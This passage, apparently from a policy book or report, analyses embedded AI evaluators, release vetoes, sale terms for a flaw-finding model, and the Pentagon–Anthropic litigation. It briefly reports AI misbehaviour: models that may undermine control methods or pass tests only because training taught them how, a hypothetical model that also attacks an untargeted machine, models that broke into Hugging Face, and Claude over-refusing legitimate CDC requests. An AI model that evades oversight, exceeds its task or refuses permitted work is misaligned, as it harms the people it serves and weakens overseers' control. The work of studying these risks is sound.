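OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the evaluators described their own terms in some detail. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers work on whether models try to undermine the methods meant to keep them, or their successors, under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Their terms differ from METR's at Anthropic:

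| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, from October | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access to systems | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with selected tests and past transcripts |
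| Publication | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with no company veto | Two reports, on training incentives and on testing, internal use and detection | A report that Transluce edits, with no results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrowly defined categories, which METR may publicly question | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

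METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that METR had proposed a broader survey. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on an assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down. Goodfire's work could make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hardly an independent check on whether OpenAI should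 release them.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results on internal-only models, which OpenAI has not yet decided whether to release, so the public could not learn from its report of any serious danger it found in them. The people who oversee the company would know, because the full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee, but its published terms don't mention a right to delay a release.

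Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This may prevent Apollo from publishing gossip or mistakes, but an employee's warning is most useful when nobody in charge wants to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers still wouldn't know how serious the missing information was.

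### A first phase or a retreat

OpenAI presents the agreements as a beginning. It told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). There is some support for this in the plans, since OpenAI and Transluce intend to start a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with wider access and information on how test results affect release decisions. A company that lets outsiders handle unreleased models for the first time also has good security reasons to start with a few people and a narrow task.

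Critics see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also objected that the arrangements made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week, although Altman had already publicly promised far more.

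The critics are right that OpenAI had not kept the promise by November. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, stated that its access was "not comparable" to employee-level access. But the promise had no deadline, so it is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned it. The "first phase" description will look fair if the evaluators who return in 2027 can speak freely with staff and publish findings on unreleased models, but not if OpenAI repeats the same short projects with the same restrictions.

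According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked its November announcement to a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the Accord on 29 September. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Anthropic describes the Accord's evaluation pledge as a promise to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, while OpenAI describes it as an agreement to independent assessments of its safety controls. A six-week assessment on restricted terms could probably satisfy the pledge as either company describes it. OpenAI may therefore have kept its promise to the White House but not the one Altman made to the public.

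### Whether a government should be able to block a release

Ough suggested that Amodei's September pledge might last because it could keep legislators from regulating the companies. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. He outlined five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on speed to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement, and measures to pace the most advanced development. He also wrote that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

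A law could require testing without giving anyone the power to block a release. A company would have to publish a bad result but could launch the model the next day. Publishing the result would still help customers and people at risk protect themselves. If the company released the weights openly, though, any warning would come too late.

The unilateralist's curse is one argument for going further. In the earlier example, the chance that at least one of five developers released a moderately harmful system was about 58%. Suppose a regulator that is no better than the developers at judging the system makes a single decision that binds all five. It would wrongly approve the system about 16% of the time, so the chance of a release would fall to about 9% (58% × 16%). But it would also block about 16% of moderately beneficial systems, nearly all of which at least one developer would otherwise have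 released.

If better information made the regulator's typical error half that of a developer, the chance of a harmful release would fall to about 1%, and the regulator would block only about 2% of the beneficial systems. It might achieve this by combining the developer's tests with its own and with secret intelligence about weapons and attackers. But without a right to inspect, it might see only the developer's tests. It would then probably share the developer's mistakes, and its power to block releases would add little protection.

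A rule that applied to everyone would also protect cautious companies from competitors who use the delay to overtake them. Unlike a private agreement to hold back, it would carry no antitrust risk. And the people who bear the risk of a release could, at least in principle, hold elected officials to account for the decision, which they can't do with a company's managers.

One serious objection is that regulators may not know what to test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to escape human control. Models may do well on a company's tests only because their training taught them how to pass. She worried that people were talking about auditing before companies had made claims precise enough to audit. An official using an unreliable test could block a safe model or falsely reassure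 people about a dangerous one.

Cotra's objection applies less to dangers that people can observe directly. Testers can check whether a model takes over an infusion pump in a laboratory, even if they can't measure its hidden intentions. A government could begin with a short list of severe, testable dangers and require companies to publish as much evidence as they safely can about other dangers. Independent scientists could then develop better tests before officials had to rely on them.

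Governments can also misuse the power or apply it clumsily. The June order on Fable 5 cut off every customer at once. Supporters of a blocking power could argue that an orderly decision before launch would have done less damage. Opponents could reply that a government might use a standing veto to punish a company that refused a military contract or to protect a favoured rival. The law could limit both problems by defining the grounds for blocking a model, setting a deadline, requiring written reasons and allowing a court appeal.

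The objection that such a law would entrench large firms is harder to answer. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. At a nine-person firm, a team that size would equal two-thirds of the staff, and the founders would have to stop their own work to answer its questions. A company with thousands of employees could absorb the disruption, help officials write the tests and then describe its smaller competitors as unsafe. Critics who called Anthropic's choice of partners for Mythos Preview a cartel would have more reason to complain if a law kept new companies out, especially one that the leading companies had asked for.

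But exempting small firms would leave a large gap, because a criminal could use a flaw-finding model just as well if it came from a small firm. A fairer law would apply only to models with specified dangerous capabilities, regardless of who made them. The government could pay for small developers' tests and publish its testing methods so that they could prepare. It could also bar the officials who decide on releases from owning shares in AI companies, or from working for one soon after leaving their posts. These measures would reduce the advantage of large firms, though probably not remove it.

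A national veto also can't stop a foreign group from releasing similar weights, so, like a company's own restraint, it may delay the spread of such capabilities by only about six months.

The case for a power to block releases is strongest for open releases of models that would clearly help people cause severe harm. It is weaker for restricted access, which a government could end if the model proved dangerous. Blocking either kind of release would not protect the public from a model that the company kept running for its own staff. A government worried about models like those that broke into Hugging Face would also need the power to inspect and stop internal use.

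## Negotiating the terms of a sale

When no law governs what a seller may hand over, the buyer and seller have to settle most of these questions in the contract, and nobody in the negotiation represents the people the buyer might harm. The seller has the most power just before it signs, because afterwards it has only the terms it obtained and whatever technical control it kept.

Suppose the nine-person firm has found a more patient buyer, a security company that wants to license the flaw-finding model for three years.

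### Terms that keep some control

The founders first need to vet the buyer by finding out who owns and controls it, who will use the model and for what, and whether export rules allow the deal. Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese-controlled companies, including those operating through third countries. When it announced the policy in 2025, it set the threshold at more than 50 per cent ownership. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reproduced, Amodei said that the rule had cost Anthropic significant short-term business and that, as far as he knew, no other leading developer had one. A percentage threshold is easy to apply but also easy to get around. A company would pass even if a Chinese investor held 49 per cent of its shares and had the right to choose its chief executive. Ownership can also change after the signing, so the founders should require the buyer to report any change and should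 repeat the check every year.

A use restriction has to be precise enough that both sides would agree on whether a given use violates it. "No malicious use" is too vague, because the security company might think it legitimate to break into a suspected thief's computer. "No use against any computer without its owner's written permission" is much clearer. But even a clear restriction binds only the people who accept it, and the seller may never learn of a violation. The Pentagon, for example, used Anthropic's model Claude under a policy that forbade certain uses. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing that policy and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

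A developer can partly enforce a restriction by training the model to refuse forbidden requests, though a buyer with the weights can train the refusals away. Models also sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, and Anthropic had to work with the government and its own partners to fix the problem.

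Monitoring is the founders' best chance of discovering a violation. If the model runs on their server, they can log every request. If the buyer has a copy, they need a right to inspect its records, though the buyer can still run a second copy that keeps none. The buyer can fairly object that the logs would show which of its clients have weak security, but an independent auditor could read them and report only violations. The founders should care more about the chance of detection than about the size of the penalty. If a forbidden use would earn the buyer $5 million and an auditor would catch one violation in ten, the buyer gains on average unless each discovery costs it more than $50 million. A small firm is unlikely to negotiate a penalty that large, and courts in many countries won't enforce one far above the actual loss.

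Limits on resale forbid the buyer to pass the model on, or require anyone who receives it to accept the same restrictions. But the buyer could get around these limits without passing on the model, by selling lists of the flaws it finds with the model or by training another model on its answers, a practice called distillation. The contract should therefore cover the model's outputs as well as the model. The founders should also specify how the buyer must store any copy, because the contract can't bind someone who steals one.

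A right to suspend access lets the founders react to a danger they did not foresee. If they host the model themselves, they can cut off access within minutes. Once the buyer holds the weights, the founders can only demand that the buyer stop using them, and they can't verify that every copy has been deleted. Suspension can cut off innocent users, as the June order on Fable 5 did. The contract should list the events that justify suspension and require notice unless the danger is immediate.

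If the security company is itself sold, a change-of-control clause would end the licence or require the founders' consent. A condition is harder to protect when the founders sell their own firm, because the new owner controls the company that would have to enforce it. The founders could keep a personal right to sue, but they would probably be working for the company they had to sue. An outside trustee with money for a lawsuit and no power to waive the condition as a favour would be better placed to enforce it, but few buyers will accept one without paying less.

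Restrictions on use and resale, monitoring, and suspension all work much better if the founders never hand over the weights. If they can win only one term, it should be not handing over the weights, even if that means accepting a lower price.

### Honesty in the talks

Under American contract law, a seller may not lie or tell half-truths and must correct an earlier statement that has become misleading, but it does not have to volunteer everything it knows. Suppliers of dangerous goods must also warn of hazards that users would not expect, though courts have not settled how far this duty covers AI models. The professional codes go further by requiring disclosure of a system's limits and potential problems.

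Suppose the founders ran 200 tests in which they told the model to examine one infusion pump, and in three of them it also attacked a nearby machine. Telling the buyer that "the model passed our tests on pumps" may be true, but it hides the attacks, which the buyer most needs to know about. The founders should report the three runs and list what they have not tested. If they discover a fourth case on the morning of the signing, they should report that too, even if it delays the deal.

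The founders should also disclose every restriction they have trained into the model. A buyer who discovers an undisclosed restriction during an emergency has lost the chance to arrange an alternative, and will reasonably wonder what else the seller has hidden.

Developers may keep some things to themselves, such as the lowest price they would accept or how badly they need the money, but they may not invent a rival bidder to hurry the buyer or claim that the law requires a safety term when they simply want it.

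A warning about what the model can do also makes it more attractive to a buyer with bad intentions. The founders should therefore vet the buyer before describing the capability in detail. They can then demonstrate an attack on their own server without giving the buyer working code.

The buyer owes the founders an honest account of its plans. It may say that it has no interest in a certain use and still refuse a term forbidding that use. The refusal doesn't prove that the buyer is lying, since the buyer may want to keep its options open or avoid setting a precedent. But when the founders decide whether to sell, they should assume that the use could happen.

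Warning the buyer does not protect patients, so any secrecy clause should allow warnings to regulators, outside evaluators and the makers of affected equipment. An honest buyer would lose little from this exception, and the firm's engineer would not have to choose between her contract and her duty to report a danger.

### GPT-3 and Microsoft

OpenAI's licence for its language model GPT-3 shows how much control a seller can give a partner. In June 2020 OpenAI began offering the model through an online service, partly because it could then cut off customers who misused it. In September Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to use GPT-3 in its own products. Other customers kept access to the service, but MIT Technology Review reported that only Microsoft would get the underlying code.

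The companies did not publish the contract, so outsiders can't tell whether it forbade any uses or let OpenAI audit how Microsoft used the model. OpenAI could still suspend its own customers, but it apparently had to rely on Microsoft to police its own. This risk was probably acceptable for GPT-3, because the model's most likely misuses were spam and disinformation and Microsoft had a reputation to protect. The same arrangement would be much riskier for a model that finds flaws in medical equipment.

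Later terms were stricter. OpenAI said publicly that Microsoft's licence excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. The contract also prohibited Microsoft from building its own powerful general-purpose AI, according to *Microsoft joins AI firms calling for caution with cutting-edge models*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

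The companies removed that prohibition when they renegotiated in 2025. OpenAI announced that Microsoft could now pursue AGI alone or with others, and that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and include models built after AGI. An independent panel would have to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

The AGI exclusion could have been a powerful safety term, because it would have kept the most capable systems from the buyer. But it depended on a vague definition, and both companies had money at stake in how the board applied it. A term tied to a test would leave less to argue about. For example, the founders could exclude any later version of their model that, in testing, takes over a hospital network without human help.

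The ban on Microsoft's own work is harder to defend as a safety measure, because it also protected OpenAI from a much richer competitor. Neither term gave anyone outside the two companies a right to object when the two changed it. Microsoft now aims to release state-of-the-art models by 2027.

### Google's purchase of DeepMind

Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind, a London AI laboratory. Neither side published the contract, so what is publicly known about its terms comes mainly from the press and from later remarks by DeepMind's leaders. Press reports put the price at between about $400 million and $650 million. The Information reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Demis Hassabis, a DeepMind co-founder, later said the terms ruled out military use of its technology. In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported a further agreement,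 under which the ethics board would control any AGI that DeepMind built.

If these accounts are right, DeepMind's founders won stronger conditions than most sellers could get. The conditions seem to have achieved little. Google never named the ethics board's members, and the published accounts describe only one meeting, at SpaceX in 2015. The founders then spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure that would give the laboratory more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Google had ended those talks and that a board consisting mostly of senior Google executives would oversee the laboratory's ethics.

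In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI group. A ban on military use of DeepMind's technology would then have been difficult to apply, because the combined laboratory was building the models for Google's general products. In 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 of the laboratory's employees had signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organisations.

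Google made a separate promise to the public in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 it deleted these pledges from its published principles. Hassabis co-wrote the post explaining the new principles, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to support national security.

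Hassabis may have sincerely changed his mind as competition between states intensified. But a condition meant to last decades should not depend on whether the seller, who now works for the buyer, still supports it. Nobody has shown that Google broke the 2014 contract, because no outsider has seen what it required or how long its conditions lasted. A laboratory selling itself today should ask for published conditions that cover any system derived from its work, and for an ethics board with named members, regular meetings and the power to go to court.

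### The Pentagon's demand and Anthropic's two limits

A state is an unusual buyer because it can change the law that governs its own purchases. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025. That July, Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the department allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

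That autumn, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing the department, its contractors and subcontractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every departmental contract for AI services.

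Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that military decisions belonged to the department, not private companies. He repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers if it decided that Anthropic was the wrong one.

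The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February, in remarks quoted by WFMD, that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. But the department objected to letting a supplier set limits beyond the law. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that the department had many other vendors to choose from and none of them would ever hold a veto over it.

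Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, made a more practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He took this as a claim to an "approval role" in military operations. The court in California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and described the proposal as an offer to permit exceptions. Even if Anthropic meant to be flexible, this was a poor term to offer, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone, and the company would have to judge an operation it barely understood.

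The two sides also disagreed about the use of Claude in a particular mission. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned that use while talking to one of the department's software suppliers. Amodei told the department that the company did not object to it, but the remark had already added to the department's distrust.

### The sanction and two court rulings

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers that could compromise government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second implied that national security depended on it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

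The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month transition for some of them. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here", but they reached no agreement.

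Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court:

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures under review | The designation under section 3252 of Title 10, and the wider orders against Anthropic | The designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose a risk under that law | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
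| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to follow the required procedure | Unlawful | Harmless |
| Result | Struck down, with a permanent injunction | Upheld by two judges to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. She also held that the department was free to choose its AI supplier, but had broken the law by imposing much broader penalties without a sound basis.

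The appeals court had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes it as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with military procurement during the war with Iran. In September, the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) held that the law covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that, on this reading, Anthropic manipulated Claude simply by training it not to do certain tasks, whatever its motives. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges thought the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence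 system relying on Claude might fail to engage.

Under the ruling, a seller that trains a restriction into its model may count as a security risk, even though buyers can easily ignore a restriction written only into the contract. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the same reasoning could reach a cloud company that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills. It also notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals that the majority cited. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said that Congress meant to stop threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

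Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that it raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because since 2018 the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

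The California injunction still blocks the broader sanctions. The department can exclude Claude from its own contracts, but Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that contractors need not remove it until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael said on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he described go well beyond the two limits in the court record, and he did not explain the difference.

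### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published extracts on 28 February. Critics said the first version was too weak, and within days the two sides added a term on surveillance.

| Issue | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
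| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, consistent with existing law |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or departmental policy requires human control |
| Means of control | A usage policy, with no view of how the department uses the model | Use only through the cloud, with OpenAI's own safety systems and security-cleared staff |

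OpenAI's surveillance term is in some ways stricter than Anthropic's. It applies even if the surveillance isn't "mass", and the added wording covers tracking people with personal data bought from companies. OpenAI's weapons term is weaker, because it forbids only what other rules already forbid. The department's main directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI said the department could not loosen the term by changing its policy, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when OpenAI signed it, but the published extracts don't make this entirely clear.

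OpenAI kept more technical control than Anthropic had. It can update its safety systems, and because the models run in the cloud, the department can't install them directly in a drone. In a memo to his staff that leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater". He was describing a competitor that had just taken his customer, but outsiders can't test his claim or OpenAI's without seeing the full contract.

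The agreement also shows that the department was willing to accept some written limits. OpenAI may have succeeded because it started from the department's clause and tied its limits to existing law, while Anthropic asked for limits that the law did not contain.

### Whether a supplier should limit lawful uses

Those who side with the department start from democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, Congress can cut off money for a programme, and courts can stop an illegal one, but nobody elected Amodei. If a handful of companies make all the most capable models, their terms of service could determine how a country defends itself. A supplier may also draw its limits badly. For example, some missile defences must fire faster than a person can react, and a ban aimed at hunting drones might cover them. The department's supporters also argue that a company that considers its product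 so dangerous is poorly placed to claim that elected officials should have less say over it. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a pro-Trump think tank backing the department pointed to Anthropic's own warnings about the threat from advanced AI.

Anthropic's supporters reply that declining to sell something for a particular use does not overrule the government, because the government can still buy from someone else, build its own system, or ask Congress for the power to compel a sale. Workers at OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, although their employers compete with it. Former military leaders, who care whether weapons work, also filed one.

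Limiting a buyer to "lawful" uses also permits more than it seems to. American agencies have bought location records and other personal data that they would have needed a warrant to demand, and AI could combine such records into a detailed profile of almost anyone. Government lawyers often interpret the relevant law in secret, and the people affected may never find out. The accountability argument is weaker where voters and courts can't see what the government is doing.

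It helps to separate limits based on reliability from those based on conscience. A supplier knows a good deal about how its product fails, so it can limit unreliable uses much as an aircraft maker warns of the speed at which a wing may break. Such a limit should come with a test and end when the system passes. Anthropic's argument about autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. A limit based on conscience may never end. A supplier may still refuse to take part in something it thinks wrong, but it should say so plainly rather than present its objection as technical.

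Either kind of limit is fair if the buyer knows about it before signing and can go elsewhere. The supplier should not reserve the right to approve individual operations, since that would give it a share in decisions for which it can't answer to voters. The government may refuse to buy on the supplier's terms. Punishing the supplier's unrelated business goes much further than refusing to buy, because a company that faces ruin if it says no can't freely agree.

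If a defence ministry wanted the flaw-finding model, the founders could offer it for testing and repairing the ministry's own systems, and state in writing which attacks they would not support. A security-cleared auditor could check compliance without revealing secrets to the founders. The contract should also give the ministry several months to change suppliers if the two sides cannot agree, so that neither can use the threat of a sudden cut-off to win a dispute over terms.

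## What is owed when an agreement is broken

Some agreements that developers make about dangerous systems will fail. A buyer may use a model for something the licence forbids, a company may withdraw a safety promise, or a laboratory may release a system that its rivals expected it to withhold. The type of failure affects what the parties owe each other much more than what they owe everyone else.

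### Contracts, promises and understandings

A breach of contract is usually the easiest kind of breach to prove. Suppose the security company that licensed the flaw-finding model uses it to break into a suspected thief's computer without permission. The founders can point to the term the company broke, and a court can award them damages or order the company to stop. But outsiders can't check for a breach if they have never seen the contract, as with Google's purchase of DeepMind.

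When a company abandons a public promise, people may have relied on it even if they have no contract to enforce. An engineer might have joined the company because it promised to stop at a certain level of danger, and a legislator might have dropped a bill for the same reason. American courts sometimes enforce a promise on which someone reasonably relied, but a member of the public would struggle to show that a safety policy was a definite promise to her. Her moral claim is stronger. A company that encourages people to rely on its promise, and gains staff or goodwill because they do, owes them an explanation and some effort to limit the damage when it abandons it, even if its policy allowed for changes.

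Rival developers may also limit releases because each expects the other to do the same. If they have written nothing down, one may release a model and sincerely deny having broken any agreement. No court is likely to intervene, and a written agreement to limit releases could violate antitrust law. The other developer can respond only through its own later conduct.

### When a breach frees the other side

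American courts distinguish minor breaches from material ones, which deprive the other party of much of what it bargained for. They also consider whether the party at fault is likely to remedy the breach and whether it acted in good faith. If the security company pays a week late, the founders can claim for any loss but must keep providing the service. If the company attacks other people's computers, the founders can suspend the service, and end the licence if the company doesn't remedy the breach.

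Sometimes the founders will only suspect a breach. In sales of goods, American law lets a party with reasonable grounds for doubt demand an assurance that the other side will perform. If none comes within a reasonable time, at most 30 days, the party can treat the silence as a refusal to perform. A software licence may not fall under that rule, but the founders could write a similar one into theirs. Developers who suspect each other of a breach could also use such a rule, because it gives an innocent party the chance to explain.

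Changed circumstances excuse a party only when an event both sides assumed would not happen makes the promise impracticable or pointless to keep. Higher costs and stronger competition don't normally count, because people make contracts partly to protect themselves against such changes. If someone else published the flaw-finding model's methods, a promise to keep those methods secret might lose its purpose, but the founders could not abandon the promise merely because a competitor was making more money.

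Courts may also refuse to enforce a term that is contrary to public policy, meaning that enforcing it would seriously harm the public. A secrecy clause that stopped the founders from warning the manufacturer of a dangerous infusion pump might be unenforceable for this reason. The rest of the licence would usually still apply, so the founders could warn the manufacturer but could not publish the buyer's business plans.

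None of these rules cancels the duty not to harm third parties. The founders owe that duty to patients with infusion pumps regardless of any agreement, so the security company can't release them from it by breaking its promises. If the company stops paying for monitoring, the founders can stop running the model, but they can't keep running it without monitoring, because the monitoring also protected patients.

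A competitor's conduct can change what the duty requires in practice, since a release adds less danger if attackers can already download an equivalent model. But the founders need evidence that the models are equivalent, and a competitor's bad behaviour isn't evidence of that.

### Why restraint between rivals holds or fails

Game theorists study this problem with the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two laboratories must each decide whether to hold back a dangerous model or release it. If both hold back, each receives a payoff of 3. If both release, each receives 1. If only one releases, it receives 5 and the other receives 0. Each laboratory does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

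The result can change if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each laboratory holds back until the other releases, and then releases in every later round. Let δ be the weight a laboratory gives to the next round compared with the present one, including its estimate of the chance that there will be a next round. Continued restraint is worth R/(1 − δ). Breaking the understanding is worth T now and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good when:

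δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the minimum is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5, so a laboratory that gives the next round at least half the weight of the present one has a selfish reason to hold back. If releasing first brought a lasting lead worth 20, the minimum would rise to about 0.89. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when a laboratory thinks it could win the race outright with the next model, or when it may go bankrupt before the next round.

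This calculation assumes that each laboratory notices immediately when the other breaks the understanding. If it notices with probability q, the condition becomes:

δ ≥ (T − R)/[(T − R) + q(R − P)]

With the original payoffs, this simplifies to 1/(1 + q).

| Chance of noticing a breach | Minimum weight on the next round |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.91 |

A laboratory can't retaliate against a breach it never discovers. Rivals will probably notice a public release, but they may never learn that a company is secretly letting its own staff use a dangerous model. Outside evaluators with good access, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026, could make restraint more stable by making breaches more likely to be discovered.

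Mistaken accusations are also dangerous. If the laboratories have a 10% chance in each round of wrongly concluding that one of them has cheated, permanent retaliation will end their restraint after ten rounds on average, even if both are honest. A shorter punishment does less damage. When breaches are always visible, two rounds of retaliation followed by a fresh start would deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62.

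The payoffs cover only the two laboratories. If a laboratory retaliates by releasing a dangerous model, much of the harm falls on people who broke no agreement. The laboratory should first try responses that don't endanger those people, such as publicising the breach, withdrawing technical help or ending joint projects. These penalties may be too weak to deter a company that expects to win the whole market, which is one reason to want a law that binds both sides.

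### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind. It defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release if the safeguards were not ready in time. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped that general commitment.

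In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still promised to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But Anthropic moved some stronger measures, including security meant to stop states from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and it would not commit to following them on its own.

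Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its tests were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The US government had been slow to act on AI safety. One company might also be unable to build some safeguards, since a RAND report had described the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

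Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund reported a further argument, that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it could trigger a pause.

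Critics argued that people had relied on the pledge. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects earlier remarks by Anthropic's staff. Evan Hubinger, for example, had told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". He later replied that he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, and that he had not claimed they would never move. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

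Neither Mowshowitz nor Habryka thought Anthropic should pause merely because it had promised to. Mowshowitz welcomed its honesty in changing the policy before violating it. But both thought Anthropic should be held to account for a promise it had benefited from.

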